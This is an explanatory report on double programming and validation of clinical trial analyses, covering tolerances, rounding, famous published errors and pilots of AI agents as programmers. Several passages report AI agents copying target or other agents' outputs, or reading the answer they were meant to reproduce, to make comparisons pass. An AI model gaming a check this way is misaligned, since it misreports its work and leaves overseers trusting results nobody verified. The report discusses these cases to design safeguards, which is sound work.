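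| Double programming for the 5 hard variables only | 5 | 1.5 |
| The same, plus a code review of the 95 easy variables | 5 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus a code review of all 100 variables | 5 | 2.5 |

Five validation programs and a full code review catch as many errors as a hundred validation programs. The first five programs catch 1.5 errors, and the other 95 together catch about 0.9. The review also finds errors that comparing outputs misses because the original and validation programs share them.

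This result depends on how many errors the review finds. If it finds only a fifth of them, the last row drops from 2.5 to 1.9. If the team also mistakes two of the hard variables for easy ones and only reviews them, it drops to 1.4. The students who read the second railway signalling program found just over half of its planted faults on average, but a trial reviewer who misreads a specification the same way the programmers did may find far fewer of the shared errors. The example also treats all errors as equally harmful, although one wrong primary outcome can matter more than ten wrong listings.

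Gupta and Sabat Stofsel go further by proposing to replace double programming of SDTM tables with other checks. Their argument is strongest for the standard parts of these tables, because published rules fix the names, order and types of the columns. They also propose comparing simple summaries of the raw and converted data, such as counts, missing values, averages and ranges. A count of missing first treatment dates, for example, would show that both programmers had forgotten the placebo clause, but the summaries might not reveal a few dates that were off by a day or two. The paper does not test how many errors its proposed system finds.

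An SDTM table may be simple to produce and still affect most of the trial's results. An error in the dosing records, for example, would affect many more results than one in the medical history. Finnemeyer and Phares account for this by basing a dataset's severity on the outputs that depend on it, although they consider errors in SDTM tables generally less likely.

There is a similar dispute about reusing old programs. Randall and Coar think that checking the log may be enough when a team reruns an unchanged, validated program on new data of the same structure. At the British workshops, statisticians worried about unthinking reuse. A program that passed on early data can fail on the first patient with an incomplete date, without any warning in the log. Rerunning the validation program on the new data and comparing the results would take little work and could catch this.

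Many of the units that Gamble and colleagues surveyed routinely check only the primary outcome and safety results. That focus is defensible because these results are the most likely to change medical practice. But they point out that it can leave complex derivations and important secondary outcomes unchecked, and that the program needs further validation before anyone reuses it. The alternative is to decide what to check through a risk assessment, which takes experienced statisticians' time.

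If an AI agent could write the second program at little cost, there would be less reason to limit double programming to a few outputs. With an agent as reliable as the programmers in the invented trial, validation programs for the 95 easy variables would produce only about two discrepancies to investigate, one of them probably the agent's own mistake. These programs would not catch errors that both programs share, nearly all of which are in the five hard variables. A team that saved money by using an agent for the easy variables could spend it on a careful review of the hard ones.

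## How discrepancies between two programs are resolved

When a comparison report lists discrepancies, the team has to find the cause of each one and decide which value goes into the trial report. If the validation programmer simply adjusts the second program until its output matches the first, it is no longer an independent check.

### From the first mismatch to sign-off

One mistake can cause hundreds of discrepancies. If a program leaves two patients out of the safety population, for example, the percentages in every safety table may change. It therefore saves time to work in a fixed order:

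1. Check that both programs read the same data cut (the copy of the trial database saved on a particular date) and selected the same patients.
2. Pair the rows by patient, visit and test, and list any row that only one program produced.
3. Find the earliest dataset that differs, and the earliest variable in it.
4. Identify the cause.
5. Decide which value is right, using the specification and the statistical analysis plan.
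6. Correct the program, the specification or the data.
7. Rerun everything that depends on the correction, and repeat the comparisons.
8. Record the cause, the decision and who made it.

Suppose the production table shows headaches in 31 of 150 patients (20.7%) and the validation table shows 31 of 148 (20.9%). The headache counts agree, so the programmers check the patient-level dataset, ADSL. The validation program has excluded two patients who have a dosing record without a date. The specification does not define whether such patients count as treated, so the statistician decides that they do. The rule goes into the specification and the validation programmer applies it, which removes the discrepancies from all the safety tables.

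The pattern of discrepancies often points to the cause:

| Cause | Typical pattern | What the team changes |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | Row counts or latest dates differ | Both programs run again on the same data cut |
| Software default | Estimates agree, but intervals, quartiles or p-values differ | The specification names the option, and both programs set it |
| Rounding | Tiny differences, or one unit in the last printed digit | Both programs round at the same step |
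| Specification gap | Every patient with some unusual feature differs, and both programs follow the text | The statistician adds a rule |
| Coding error | One program contradicts the text | The programmer corrects it |

The rerun in step 7 can be the largest part of the work. Randall and Coar warn that any change to the SDTM tables will probably require updates and more validation in everything built from them. Comparisons that passed before the correction need repeating too, because a change made for two patients can affect others.

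### Three weeks over one survival statistic

Deciding which program is right is harder when the method is complicated. SAS's *Numeric validation for analytical software testing*, a post by the company's head of analytics testing, Jim Metcalf, describes such a case. SAS checks its own statistical procedures by a form of double programming, in which a developer writes the procedure and a tester with a degree in the same field programs the method again in different code.

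The dispute concerned the cumulative incidence function, which gives the probability that a patient has had a particular event, such as a fatal heart attack, by a given time when another event, such as death from cancer, could prevent it. The developer had added this function, in C, to a procedure that many drug trials use. The tester found no other independent way to check it, so she wrote a 900-line program in SAS's matrix language, and her numbers differed from his. After three weeks of analysis and discussion, the developer concluded that her approach was "technically correct" and changed his code.

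The tester's own 900 lines of code settled the discrepancy only because two specialists compared the approaches until one of them changed his mind. They had no third program to break the tie. Metcalf writes that such disagreements happen "quite often", but gives no count and does not explain what the two had done differently. Because this is a company's account of a success, it also cannot show how often the tester turns out to be wrong.

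In a trial team, a discrepancy can be resolved in favor of the more senior programmer because of rank. Randall and Coar note that a junior programmer may lack the confidence to question a senior colleague's decisions and may let errors go unreported. If the tester at SAS had assumed that the developer was right, the error would have stayed in the procedure.

### Tolerances and rounding

Before any of this, the team has to decide how large a difference counts as a discrepancy. A tolerance can limit the absolute difference between two values or their relative difference, which takes the size of the values into account:

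> absolute difference = |x − y|
>
> relative difference = |x − y| ÷ ((|x| + |y|) ÷ 2)

With a tolerance of 0.001, the two measures can give opposite results:

| Production and validation values | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result: 1000.000 and 1000.005 | 0.005 (discrepancy) | 0.000005 (match) |
| P-value: 0.0495 and 0.0503 | 0.0008 (match) | 0.016 (discrepancy) |

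An absolute tolerance can flag a trivial difference in a laboratory result but pass a p-value that is below 0.05 in one program and above it in the other. Relative differences can be misleading near zero. If a patient's change from baseline is 0 in one program and 0.00000000000000003 in the other, the relative difference is 2, the largest value it can take.

By default, SAS's PROC COMPARE requires exact equality. The programmer can set a tolerance with the CRITERION option and use the METHOD option to choose between absolute, relative and percentage differences. If the programmer sets only the criterion, the procedure uses relative differences and adds a small constant to the denominator so that tiny differences between values near zero don't count as large ones. If the programmer asks for absolute differences without setting a criterion, the tolerance is 0.00001.

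Other settings matter as much as the tolerance. Without an ID statement naming the variables that identify a row, PROC COMPARE pairs rows by position, so one missing row near the top can make thousands of later rows appear to differ. It also compares only the rows and variables that both datasets contain, so it can report no unequal values even when one dataset lacks ten patients. The programmer has to read the rest of the summary or use the LISTALL option to see which rows are missing.

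Rounding before the comparison can both hide and create discrepancies. At one decimal place, 12.36 and 12.44 both become 12.4, while 12.4499 and 12.4501 become 12.4 and 12.5, although the gap between the first pair is 400 times as large. It is safer to compare unrounded analysis datasets with a small tolerance, and finished tables exactly as printed.

No single tolerance suits every variable. In *The Problems Surrounding Rounding*, McGrogan and Widel (2026) added the same four numbers in opposite orders and got 1.8095238209 and 1.8095238095. Two of the numbers exceed a billion, and a computer stores only about 16 significant digits, so the order of addition determines which digits it loses. The sums match when rounded to six decimal places but not to nine, a common choice. McGrogan and Widel recommend displaying the values in hexadecimal, which shows exactly what the computer has stored,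 and then judging whether the difference comes from storage or from the calculation. They found no general solution and warn that such a solution might hide differences worth investigating.

### Nearly equal values on either side of a cut-off

Even a difference in the tenth decimal place can change a trial's results if the two values fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. In many cancer trials, a patient has a partial response if the target tumours shrink by at least 30%. In a hypothetical example, one patient's target tumours measure 90 mm in total before treatment and 63 mm afterwards, a reduction of exactly 30%. The production program calculates 100 × 27 ÷ 90 and gets 30. The validation program first calculates 100 ÷ 90, stores it to ten decimal places as 1.1111111111, and then multiplies by 27 to get 29.9999999997, so it does not record a partial response.

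| | Production program | Validation program | Comparison with a tolerance of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 30.0000000000% | 29.9999999997% | match |
| Partial response | yes | no | discrepancy |
| Patients with a response, out of 60 | 24 (40.0%) | 23 (38.3%) | discrepancy |

The first discrepancy in the comparison report is in the response flag, although both programs apply the same rule for it. The cause is a difference in the variable before it, which passed the comparison because the difference was within the tolerance. The programmers will find it only if they compare that variable again without a tolerance.

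Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that when a system runs several versions of a program that make decisions based on rounded calculations, nobody can guarantee that the decisions will agree. Correct versions may therefore produce completely different outputs. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, gives an example with three correct versions and two cut-offs. One version's result falls on the opposite side of the first cut-off from the other two, whose results then fall on opposite sides of the second, so all three final results differ.

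Rounding both reductions to eight decimal places would solve the problem for this patient, but it only moves the cut-off from 30% to 29.999999995%. Two values just above and below the new cut-off would still lead to different decisions. In this trial no true value can fall there, because tumours are measured in whole millimetres. If a patient's tumours total at most 500 mm before treatment, the closest the reduction can come to 30% without reaching it is 0.02 percentage points away, whereas a continuous measurement has no such gap.

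Brilliant and colleagues proved that no rounding rule works in general. A rule that gave any two neighbouring numbers the same result would give 1 and 2 the same result, then 2 and 3, and so on, until every number had the same result. According to the textbook chapter, the problem has no solution unless the versions communicate.

Trial programmers can agree on a calculation, unlike program versions that are controlling an aircraft. In the tumour example, both programs could test whether 10 × 27 is at least 3 × 90, which involves only whole numbers that a computer stores exactly. The textbook chapter also describes confidence signals, which a version sends to the voting system when a value is too close to a cut-off to be reliable. Similarly, both trial programs could list the patients whose values are very near a cut-off, so that the statistician can settle those cases.

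Some cut-offs are inconsistent between units. A standard scale for grading adverse events gives its blood calcium limits in both mmol/L and mg/dL. In McGrogan and Widel's example, a result of 3.4 mmol/L is grade 3, but converting it with the usual factor of 4.007 gives 13.6 mg/dL, which is over the 13.5 limit and so grade 4. If one programmer grades the original value and the other converts it first, their grades will differ even though neither made an arithmetic mistake. Whoever writes the specification has to state which unit to use.

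### A rewritten system that matched 82.7% of cells

*A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (Yan, 2026) describes an industrial collection of SAS programs that had produced trial reports for about 15 years, with 558 components and about 373,000 lines of code. Yan rewrote the core in about 28,000 lines, ran the old and new systems on the same data from a large late-stage trial, and compared 14 types of report cell by cell. Text had to match exactly after minor clean-up, and numbers had to agree within a tolerance.

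The acceptance criterion was that at least 11 of the 14 reports should match in at least 80% of their cells. Eight did at first, and exactly 11 did after Yan made 72 fixes based on the differences between the new and old outputs. After the fixes, an average of 82.7% of cells matched, ranging from 44.9% to 99.2% across reports.

A match shows that the two systems gave the same content in that cell, but not that the content is correct, partly because of the fixes. Some fixes only helped the comparison line up rows whose labels differed slightly. Others affected the numbers, such as which patients to count in the denominator of a percentage. If the old system had used a wrong denominator, a fix that reproduced it would have raised the match rate and carried the error into the new system. Reproducing the old results may be acceptable to a company that wants a replacement with unchanged results,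 but it is a poor test of whether those results were right. A better test would be to run both systems on a trial that was not used to develop the fixes.

A mismatch doesn't prove an error either. Yan attributes the three lowest rates to layout, because the old system put treatments in rows and the new one puts them in columns, and states that the new values are correct. That may be true, but the cell comparison cannot confirm it, and the paper reports no comparison after rearranging the tables. The explanation matters because two of these three reports are the only ones the paper describes as containing confidence intervals, which often differ between programs for reasons unrelated to layout.

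The 82.7% is also an average of 14 percentages, not the share of all cells that matched, so a short table counts as much as a long listing. The rate also doesn't reflect how serious the mismatches are. In a table of 200 cells, a single wrong p-value lowers the match rate only to 99.5%, while a harmless difference in how 40 percentages are printed lowers it to 80%. Double programming normally requires an explanation for every discrepancy, so a rate of 99.2% fails that standard if nobody has explained the remaining 0.8%.

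Yan also reports a perfect match on five reports from the public Alzheimer's trial, covering 4,764 cells. However, that test compared the new system's output with its own earlier output, which Yan had saved after checking it against published figures such as the placebo group's average age. The test can detect later changes to the system, but it does not compare two separate programs.

### When the validation programmer can see the target

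Yan's fixes were legitimate because the new system was supposed to reproduce the old one, but working towards the other program's output defeats the purpose of double programming. Finnemeyer and Phares described a habit of checking against the production results, which can do harm, as the invented trial with 100 derived variables shows. The comparison in that trial produces about 4.6 discrepancies on average.

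Suppose the validation programmer treats every discrepancy as their own mistake and edits the validation program until it matches the production program. In 2.2 cases this corrects the validation program, and in 2.4 it copies a production error. None of the production program's 3.45 errors is found, and the final comparison report is as clean as it would be after a proper investigation. The habit is hard to notice because the programmer's assumption is right almost half the time.

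A match is also weaker evidence when the programmer tried several versions to get it. If two programs produce the same hazard ratio to three decimal places at the first attempt, an unrelated mistake in either is unlikely. An analysis with five choices, each between two options, has 32 possible versions. If a programmer tries them until one matches, the result shows only that one of the 32 reproduces the production value. When the production program handles tied event times differently from the analysis plan, the search will end on the same wrong option.

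An AI agent can run all 32 versions in minutes, and an instruction to "make the comparison pass" encourages it to do so. The evidence on how agents behave in this situation is indirect. Gao and Xiao's agents copied other agents' outputs when they had access to them, and one of the pilots of AI programming produced a program that read the target output it was supposed to reproduce. These cases show that an agent may use an answer it has access to, but not how often it would change a first result it had reached independently to match such an answer.

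### Protecting the second result

One safeguard is to tell the validation programmer only which variable differs, not the production values. The programmer then has to reread the rule and look for a mistake without knowing what number to aim for. However, for a yes-or-no variable, naming the patients who differ reveals the production values, since each must be the opposite of the programmer's own. An agent that can rerun the comparison without limit can also keep changing its code until the variable no longer differs. The team can prevent this by limiting reruns and requiring a reason from the specification for each change.

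A third program gives the team another result that nobody has adjusted, but it may repeat a mistake from one of the first two and make the majority wrong. In the invented trial, exactly one of the first two programs is wrong on 4.4 variables, and the third would repeat the mistake on about one of them.

Tolerances also make votes among three programs less clear. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) point out that matching within a fixed tolerance may not be transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, 3.40 matches 3.48 and 3.48 matches 3.56, but 3.40 does not match 3.56. Whether the three programs agree then depends on which pairs the team compares.

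The team can also ask an adjudicator, usually a statistician who wrote neither program, to work out the value for one or two of the affected patients by hand from the analysis plan. The adjudicator should see the two results without knowing which is the production value, so that neither the programmers' rank nor the wish to leave the report unchanged influences the decision. Because the adjudicator works from the plan, they may also notice an error in the specification that a third programmer using it would simply follow. An adjudicator cannot calculate a complicated survival statistic by hand, so in that case a third program is worth writing.

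For most variables, it seems best to hide the production values and send unresolved discrepancies to an adjudicator. The team should also save both programs' outputs from the first comparison, before anyone makes corrections. If the two programs agreed on 95 of 100 variables at first, that agreement is evidence from two separate attempts, while agreement reached on the other five after corrections is only as credible as the reasons recorded for each change.

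## Published analyses rebuilt by others

A validation programmer usually works for the same organisation as the production programmer and follows the same specification. Outsiders who rebuild a published analysis have a different employer and don't work from the original team's specification, so they can find errors that in-house checks missed. Some of the errors in the best-documented cases were very simple.

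### Cancer drugs and reversed labels

In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drug would help a patient. They started with lab-grown cancer cells whose response to each drug was already known. They picked the genes whose activity differed most between sensitive and resistant cells, and used them to sort patients' tumours into the same two groups. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center hoped to use the method, and two statisticians there tried to reproduce it.

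Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, worked backwards from the results because the published descriptions were too vague to follow. They first found a discrepancy in the data for the drug doxorubicin. The Duke team had tested its prediction on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive and 99 resistant. The public archive it cited as its source also had 122 patients, but 94 were sensitive and 28 resistant. The proportions were almost reversed, as they would be if someone had swapped the labels.

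The Duke team replied that its labels were accurate and posted its data. The file had no gene or sample names, so Baggerly and Coombes identified the cells the team had used by comparing all 8,958 rows with public measurements. One cell line in the "sensitive" group was named for its resistance to doxorubicin. Only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The Duke team then issued a correction with a new list of 95 samples. Fifteen of these were repeats, and six of the repeated samples had both labels.

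The gene list for another drug, cisplatin, was off by one row, so each published name belonged to the gene just above the one whose values the team had used. After allowing for this shift, Baggerly and Coombes reproduced 41 of the 45 entries with the Duke team's own software. The Duke paper had singled out the other four genes as biological support for the method, but the equipment used for the study had not measured two of them.

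The analysis of a third drug, pemetrexed, had both the row shift and reversed labels. By 2009 a trial was using the predictions to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin for patients with lung cancer. If the method worked at all, the reversed labels could steer patients towards the wrong drug. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the procedure without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

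Duke ended its trials in 2010, and journals retracted the main papers. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in several papers, so some of the faults may have been deliberate.

### An average that left out five countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce this result from the public data. He found out why after Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet.

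Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, found a coding error, the exclusion of available data and an unusual way of weighting the averages. The coding error was a spreadsheet formula that stopped five rows early, leaving out five of the 20 countries. With all three corrected, average growth above the 90% threshold was 2.2% a year.

The formula explains only a small part of the gap. The weighting mattered more, because each country counted equally regardless of how many years it spent above the threshold. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand had one in the data Reinhart and Rogoff used, with growth of −7.6%. Averaging the two countries gives −2.6%, while averaging the 20 years gives 1.9%.

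Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended the weighting. The argument continued into the next year, when Pollin (2014) was still answering critics in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. The original figure had already influenced policy. The politicians who cited it included the British chancellor George Osborne and the US congressman Paul Ryan, according to Pollin's LSE article *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*.

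### A trial with its two groups swapped

In December 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a trial of a support programme for patients who had been hospitalised with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. Patients in the programme averaged 0.72 further hospital admissions and emergency visits for COPD over six months, compared with 1.40 for patients with usual care. Ten months later JAMA retracted the paper because the programme group's average was actually 1.40 and the usual-care group's was 0.72.

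Aboumatar and Wise (2019) report in *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* that the trial data coded the two groups as 1 and 2, and that someone preparing the analysis datasets reversed the groups when recoding them as 0 and 1. The data analyst ran test programs, but their output showed only a variable called "arm", with no group labels. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial's own researchers discovered the error, though the notice does not describe how.

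Two biostatisticians then repeated the analysis by double programming and confirmed that the results had been reversed. The team also redid all the data preparation and found three more errors. It had missed two hospital admissions and wrongly summarised the medicines patients were taking at the start. It had also given the worst possible quality-of-life score to patients who died after the six-month study period, instead of treating their scores as missing.

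The last of these errors changed a conclusion. The original paper reported a quality-of-life score 6.69 points better in the programme group (p = 0.04). Correcting only the swapped groups would presumably have shown an equally significant harm. With the scores corrected too, the programme group was 5.18 points worse, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

The biostatistics centre at Johns Hopkins University, where the analysis was done, responded by adding a specific check instead of requiring a second program for everything. At the start and end of each program, the analyst now compares the group assignments with a list the trial team supplies separately, and a second analyst reviews the match. Baggerly and Coombes had taken a similar precaution by using names such as "sensitive" and "resistant" instead of 0 and 1.

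### What a second in-house program would have caught

None of the three teams is known to have used double programming before publication. The table gives a judgement of what comparing the two programmers' results would have shown for seven of the errors, depending on where the second programmer started.

| Error | Second program starts from the prepared data | Second program starts from the source records |
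|---|---|---|
| Cancer: sensitive and resistant cells swapped | match | discrepancy, unless both misread the labels |
| Cancer: gene names shifted by one row | discrepancy, unless both miscount the rows | discrepancy, unless both miscount the rows |
| Cancer: repeated patient samples | match | match, unless one programmer looks for repeats |
| Debt: five countries left out | discrepancy | discrepancy |
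| Debt: every country counts equally | match, if the instructions require it | match, if the instructions require it |
| COPD: treatment groups swapped | match | discrepancy, unless both misread the codes |
| COPD: worst score for later deaths | match | discrepancy, unless both misread the rule |

A second program would probably have exposed two of the seven errors if it had started from the prepared data, and could have exposed five if it had started from the source records. The COPD trial's swapped groups are the clearest example of the difference, since a validation programmer who received the finished dataset would have reproduced the wrong result exactly.

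### Reruns with and without ChatGPT

Rebuilding an analysis takes skilled people a long time, so researchers have tested whether AI can help. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2025) reports the largest such experiment with human participants. The researchers randomly assigned 288 participants to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, people passed the materials to ChatGPT and followed its guidance without reading the article, data or code.

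Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for errors and propose further tests. The organisers had already found errors in the papers but had not made them public. They counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims, for example by changing one of the main variables.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
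| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

To reproduce the results, teams ran the original authors' code, so the first row measures reruns, not reimplementation. More than 90% of human-only teams succeeded, even though the papers contained known errors.

In the search for errors, which resembles a code review, the teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that AI use led to more false reports of errors, but they note that many AI-led teams reported no errors. The AI-led teams also found a smaller share of the known errors than either of the other groups.

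The events ran from February to November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models. The AI-led teams also had to work through a chat window, which current agents do not need. The results are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. The drop in major errors found by AI-assisted teams may be more lasting if it came from people relying on the tool instead of reading the code, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

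Newer agents are much better at rerunning code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks with the original data and code, and both reproduced a large share of the findings. When the agents also received the published paper, they did slightly better overall, but their answers to tasks that were impossible for lack of data became biased, probably because the paper contains the numbers they were supposed to compute.

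### Agents that rebuild papers from their text

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task much closer to double programming. The agents had to write their own programs from the data and a description of the methods, without the original code or results. The task covered 48 papers from economics and political science journals. People had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the published results.

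First, a language model extracted the methods from each paper without the results, and copied the results tables with the numbers blanked out. An agent then wrote a Python program to fill in each table, and a separate program compared the answers with the published values cell by cell. In early versions, agents that could see the results often copied them. Kohler and colleagues therefore kept the papers and code outside the agents' workspaces, and checked each run for forbidden files and for numbers typed straight into the program.

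The study tested seven combinations of a model and an agent tool. The estimated effects had the same sign as the originals 75% to 91% of the time, while guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time. These figures leave out estimates that an agent failed to produce. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in a tool called OpenCode, produced 86% of the effects, so it got the right sign for about 78% of all effects. The same model in another tool, mini-SWE-agent, had the lowest sign agreement of the seven. OpenCode made more than twice as many tool calls as the other set-ups, and its runs took longer and cost more.

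A matching sign is far too weak a standard for a trial. Kohler and colleagues also graded each number, giving an A to values within 2% of the original, and averaged the grades for each table. Even the best combination earned an A on only about a quarter of the tables. A team that treated every table without an A as a discrepancy would have had to investigate about three-quarters of them, even though the original code was known to reproduce the published numbers.

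Some of these alarms would have been justified. Kohler and colleagues used another agent to trace each difference to its source, and the largest group came from incomplete or incorrect descriptions of the code in the papers. One paper, for example, did not state how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while OpenCode correctly assumed that 200 did. Stronger agents guessed correctly more often, so they exposed fewer of these gaps.

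People who checked a sample of the agent's explanations agreed that 49 of 53 reported differences were meaningful, but they confirmed the stated source for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about another ten. An agent can thus be good at finding real differences in the code but much less reliable at deciding who caused them, and in a trial that decision determines whether the reported number changes.

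Some of the differences were noise. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. In 25% to 32% of cases, two runs of the same agent gave values for the same effect that differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. A difference that large can turn a clear effect into no effect. Running an agent twice can expose this kind of error, but a single run that disagrees with a published value is weak evidence against that value.

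The models might also have remembered the papers from their training. Agents did no better on five papers published before their training cutoff than on five published after it, but ten papers are too few to rule out an advantage from memory.

Kohler and colleagues kept only papers whose results people could reproduce, so the experiment measures false alarms better than missed errors. If the agent had repeated a coding error from the original analysis, that would have counted as a success.

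### Why known cases cannot give an error rate

Case reports have the opposite limitation. They include only errors that somebody found, and people check some papers more closely than others. The Duke method drew scrutiny because other doctors wanted to use it, and the debt figure drew scrutiny because politicians were quoting it. An error that produces an unremarkable result in a little-read paper may never be found.

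Other cases come from researchers who report their own mistakes. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024) describes a trial whose researchers alerted the journal to "significant coding errors" within two months of publication. Retraction Watch's *‘Coding’ errors prompt retraction of paper on long COVID in kids* covers a study whose program counted children with missing data as free of symptoms. The study's errors made long COVID look less than a third as common as it should have. Such reports leave out teams that never recheck their work or don't disclose their errors.

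Errors that an in-house check catches do not appear either, because the team corrects them before publication. An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose companies make 100 serious programming errors, 60 of them slips and 40 misreadings of a rule, and use double programming throughout.

| | Slips | Misreadings | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 60 | 40 | 100 |
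| Caught by double programming | 57 | 25 | 82 |
| Published | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Later found by outsiders | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Double programming caught 82% of the errors, but an outsider would know of only the five that had passed the check and might conclude that it does not work. Slips make up 40% of those five cases but 17% of all the published errors, because outsiders find slips more easily in this example. The known cases still show that particular errors, such as a swapped treatment group, can reach publication.

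Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting errors in programs and counting how many a check finds. If they planted 40 errors and the check found 30, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. They could count false alarms by running the check on programs without planted errors. Brodeur and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but with real errors that the organisers had found earlier, which may be easier for people to find than the ones the organisers missed.

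Planted errors are a better test of code review than of double programming. If a researcher deletes the placebo clause from a finished production program, the validation programmer will probably still include it, and comparing the two programs' output will expose the deletion almost every time. But in real trials, the danger is that both programmers omit a clause because the rule is easy to misread. An error planted in one program cannot test for this, so the measured catch rate would be too high. Planting the error in the specification would show whether either programmer questions it, but not how often both misread a correct specification.

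The alternative is to rebuild a complete set of analyses, such as every trial that a company reported in one year, whether or not anyone suspects an error. The researchers would have to keep both programs' first outputs and investigate every discrepancy. To estimate how many times both programs made the same error, they would also have to check a random sample of the matching results by hand against patient records and the analysis plan. If such errors are rare, the sample has to be large, because even with no errors in 300 checked values, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

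## Pilots of AI as one of the two programmers

Drug companies and researchers have begun to test AI agents as the production programmer or the validation programmer of an analysis. Most of these pilots measure how often the agent is right by comparing its output with a reference result. A team that relies on the agent as a check also needs to know how often the agent is right when the other programmer is wrong, and very few pilots measure that.

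### Four ways to pair the programmers

An agent can be paired with a person, another session of the same model, or a model from a different developer. Any of these pairs can miss faults in the specification or the source data. For each pair, the table lists the other errors the two are likely to share, judging by the experiments on shared failures, and who is responsible for the result.

| Production program | Validation program | Errors the pair is likely to share | Who answers for the result |
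|---|---|---|---|
| Person | AI agent | Vague lines that both read in the most common way | The production programmer and whoever signs off the comparison |
| AI agent | Person | The same, plus the agent's own errors if the person has seen its code or output | The programmer who accepted the agent's code and the validation programmer |
| AI agent | Another session of the same model | Most misreadings and unstated assumptions | The people who approved the two programs |
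| AI agent | Agent from another developer | Readings that most models prefer | The people who approved the two programs |

An agent cannot take responsibility, so a person has to sign for code they did not write. When agents write both programs, a different person should approve each one. If one programmer settles the open questions for both agents, any misreading by that programmer will end up in both programs, even if the team keeps the agents fully separate.

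*Predicting native kidney volume regression after transplantation in autosomal-dominant polycystic kidney disease* is a published study in which humans did the production analysis and an AI did the validation. The researchers analysed 224 patients in R and, while revising the paper, had Claude Opus 5 write Python code to reproduce the results. They confirmed the analyses in R, reported that the results in the two languages agreed, and took full responsibility. In their statement on software, they do not mention whether Claude had the R results when it wrote its code. If it did, the agreement is much weaker evidence that the results are correct.

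The human programmer may also be using AI. *Next-Gen Statistical Programming* (Rothe, Kalappurakal and Liu) reports that Johnson & Johnson trained about 90 colleagues to program with AI in autumn 2025 and planned to train all its statistical programmers in 2026. If the production programmer's assistant runs on the same model as the validation agent, comparing their results is close to comparing two sessions of one model.

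Two sessions of one model are the easiest pair to set up. In *Claude Code 24*, the economist Scott Cunningham proposes having an agent repeat an analysis in Stata, R and Python and then compare the outputs. He treats AI coding errors as random and independent across languages, which would make it very unlikely that all three programs are wrong. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, however, agents' versions in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Cunningham's procedure is still useful for exposing differences between software packages.

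Using models from two developers should reduce the overlap, but how the team uses them also matters. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which one model queries a clinical database and drafts an answer, and a model from another provider reviews the query, the result and the draft. The reviewing model can request one repair but cannot supply a number, so any corrected number must come from a new query that passes the same checks. If the repair fails, the system gives no answer. This safeguard is sensible, but because the second model reviews a query instead of writing its own, it may accept a plausible misreading. The paper uses "independent" to mean only operational separation.

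### An agent as the validation programmer

*Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes the most detailed pilot of an agent as validation programmer. The paper comes from PharmaSUG, a conference for programmers in the drug industry, held in Boston in early summer 2026. Yan and Zhang give Merck as their employer, although PharmaSUG's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) list Yan at Kardigan Bio. They state that the views are their own, not the company's.

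The agent, which ran on Claude, received only the specification and the SDTM source data. It worked in these steps:

1. It wrote an outline with an entry for each derived variable, giving the line in the specification, the source data, the rule, any special cases and any open questions.
2. A programmer read the outline, settled the open questions and approved it.
3. The agent wrote a Python program from the approved outline.
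4. Automated checks compared the output with the validated datasets, tested it against logical rules and searched the code for bad practice.

The outline entry for the first treatment date takes the earliest start date among a patient's dosing records. It leaves the date missing if there are no records, and it flags incomplete dates because the specification has no rule for them. It does not mention dose size, which keeps placebo patients in but would give too early a date to a patient on xanomeline whose first record showed a dose of zero. A reviewer can notice this in the outline without reading code.

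The test used the public Alzheimer's trial that the R Consortium had rebuilt, with 254 patients and 51,294 records in five analysis datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Variables compared | Variables with no mismatch | Average match | Lowest match | Ambiguities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (ADSL) | 254 | 27 | 24 | 99.6% | 93.7% | 6 |
| Adverse events | 1,191 | 10 | 7 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 2 |
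| Time to event | 254 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Laboratory results | 37,132 | 5 | 4 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 0 |
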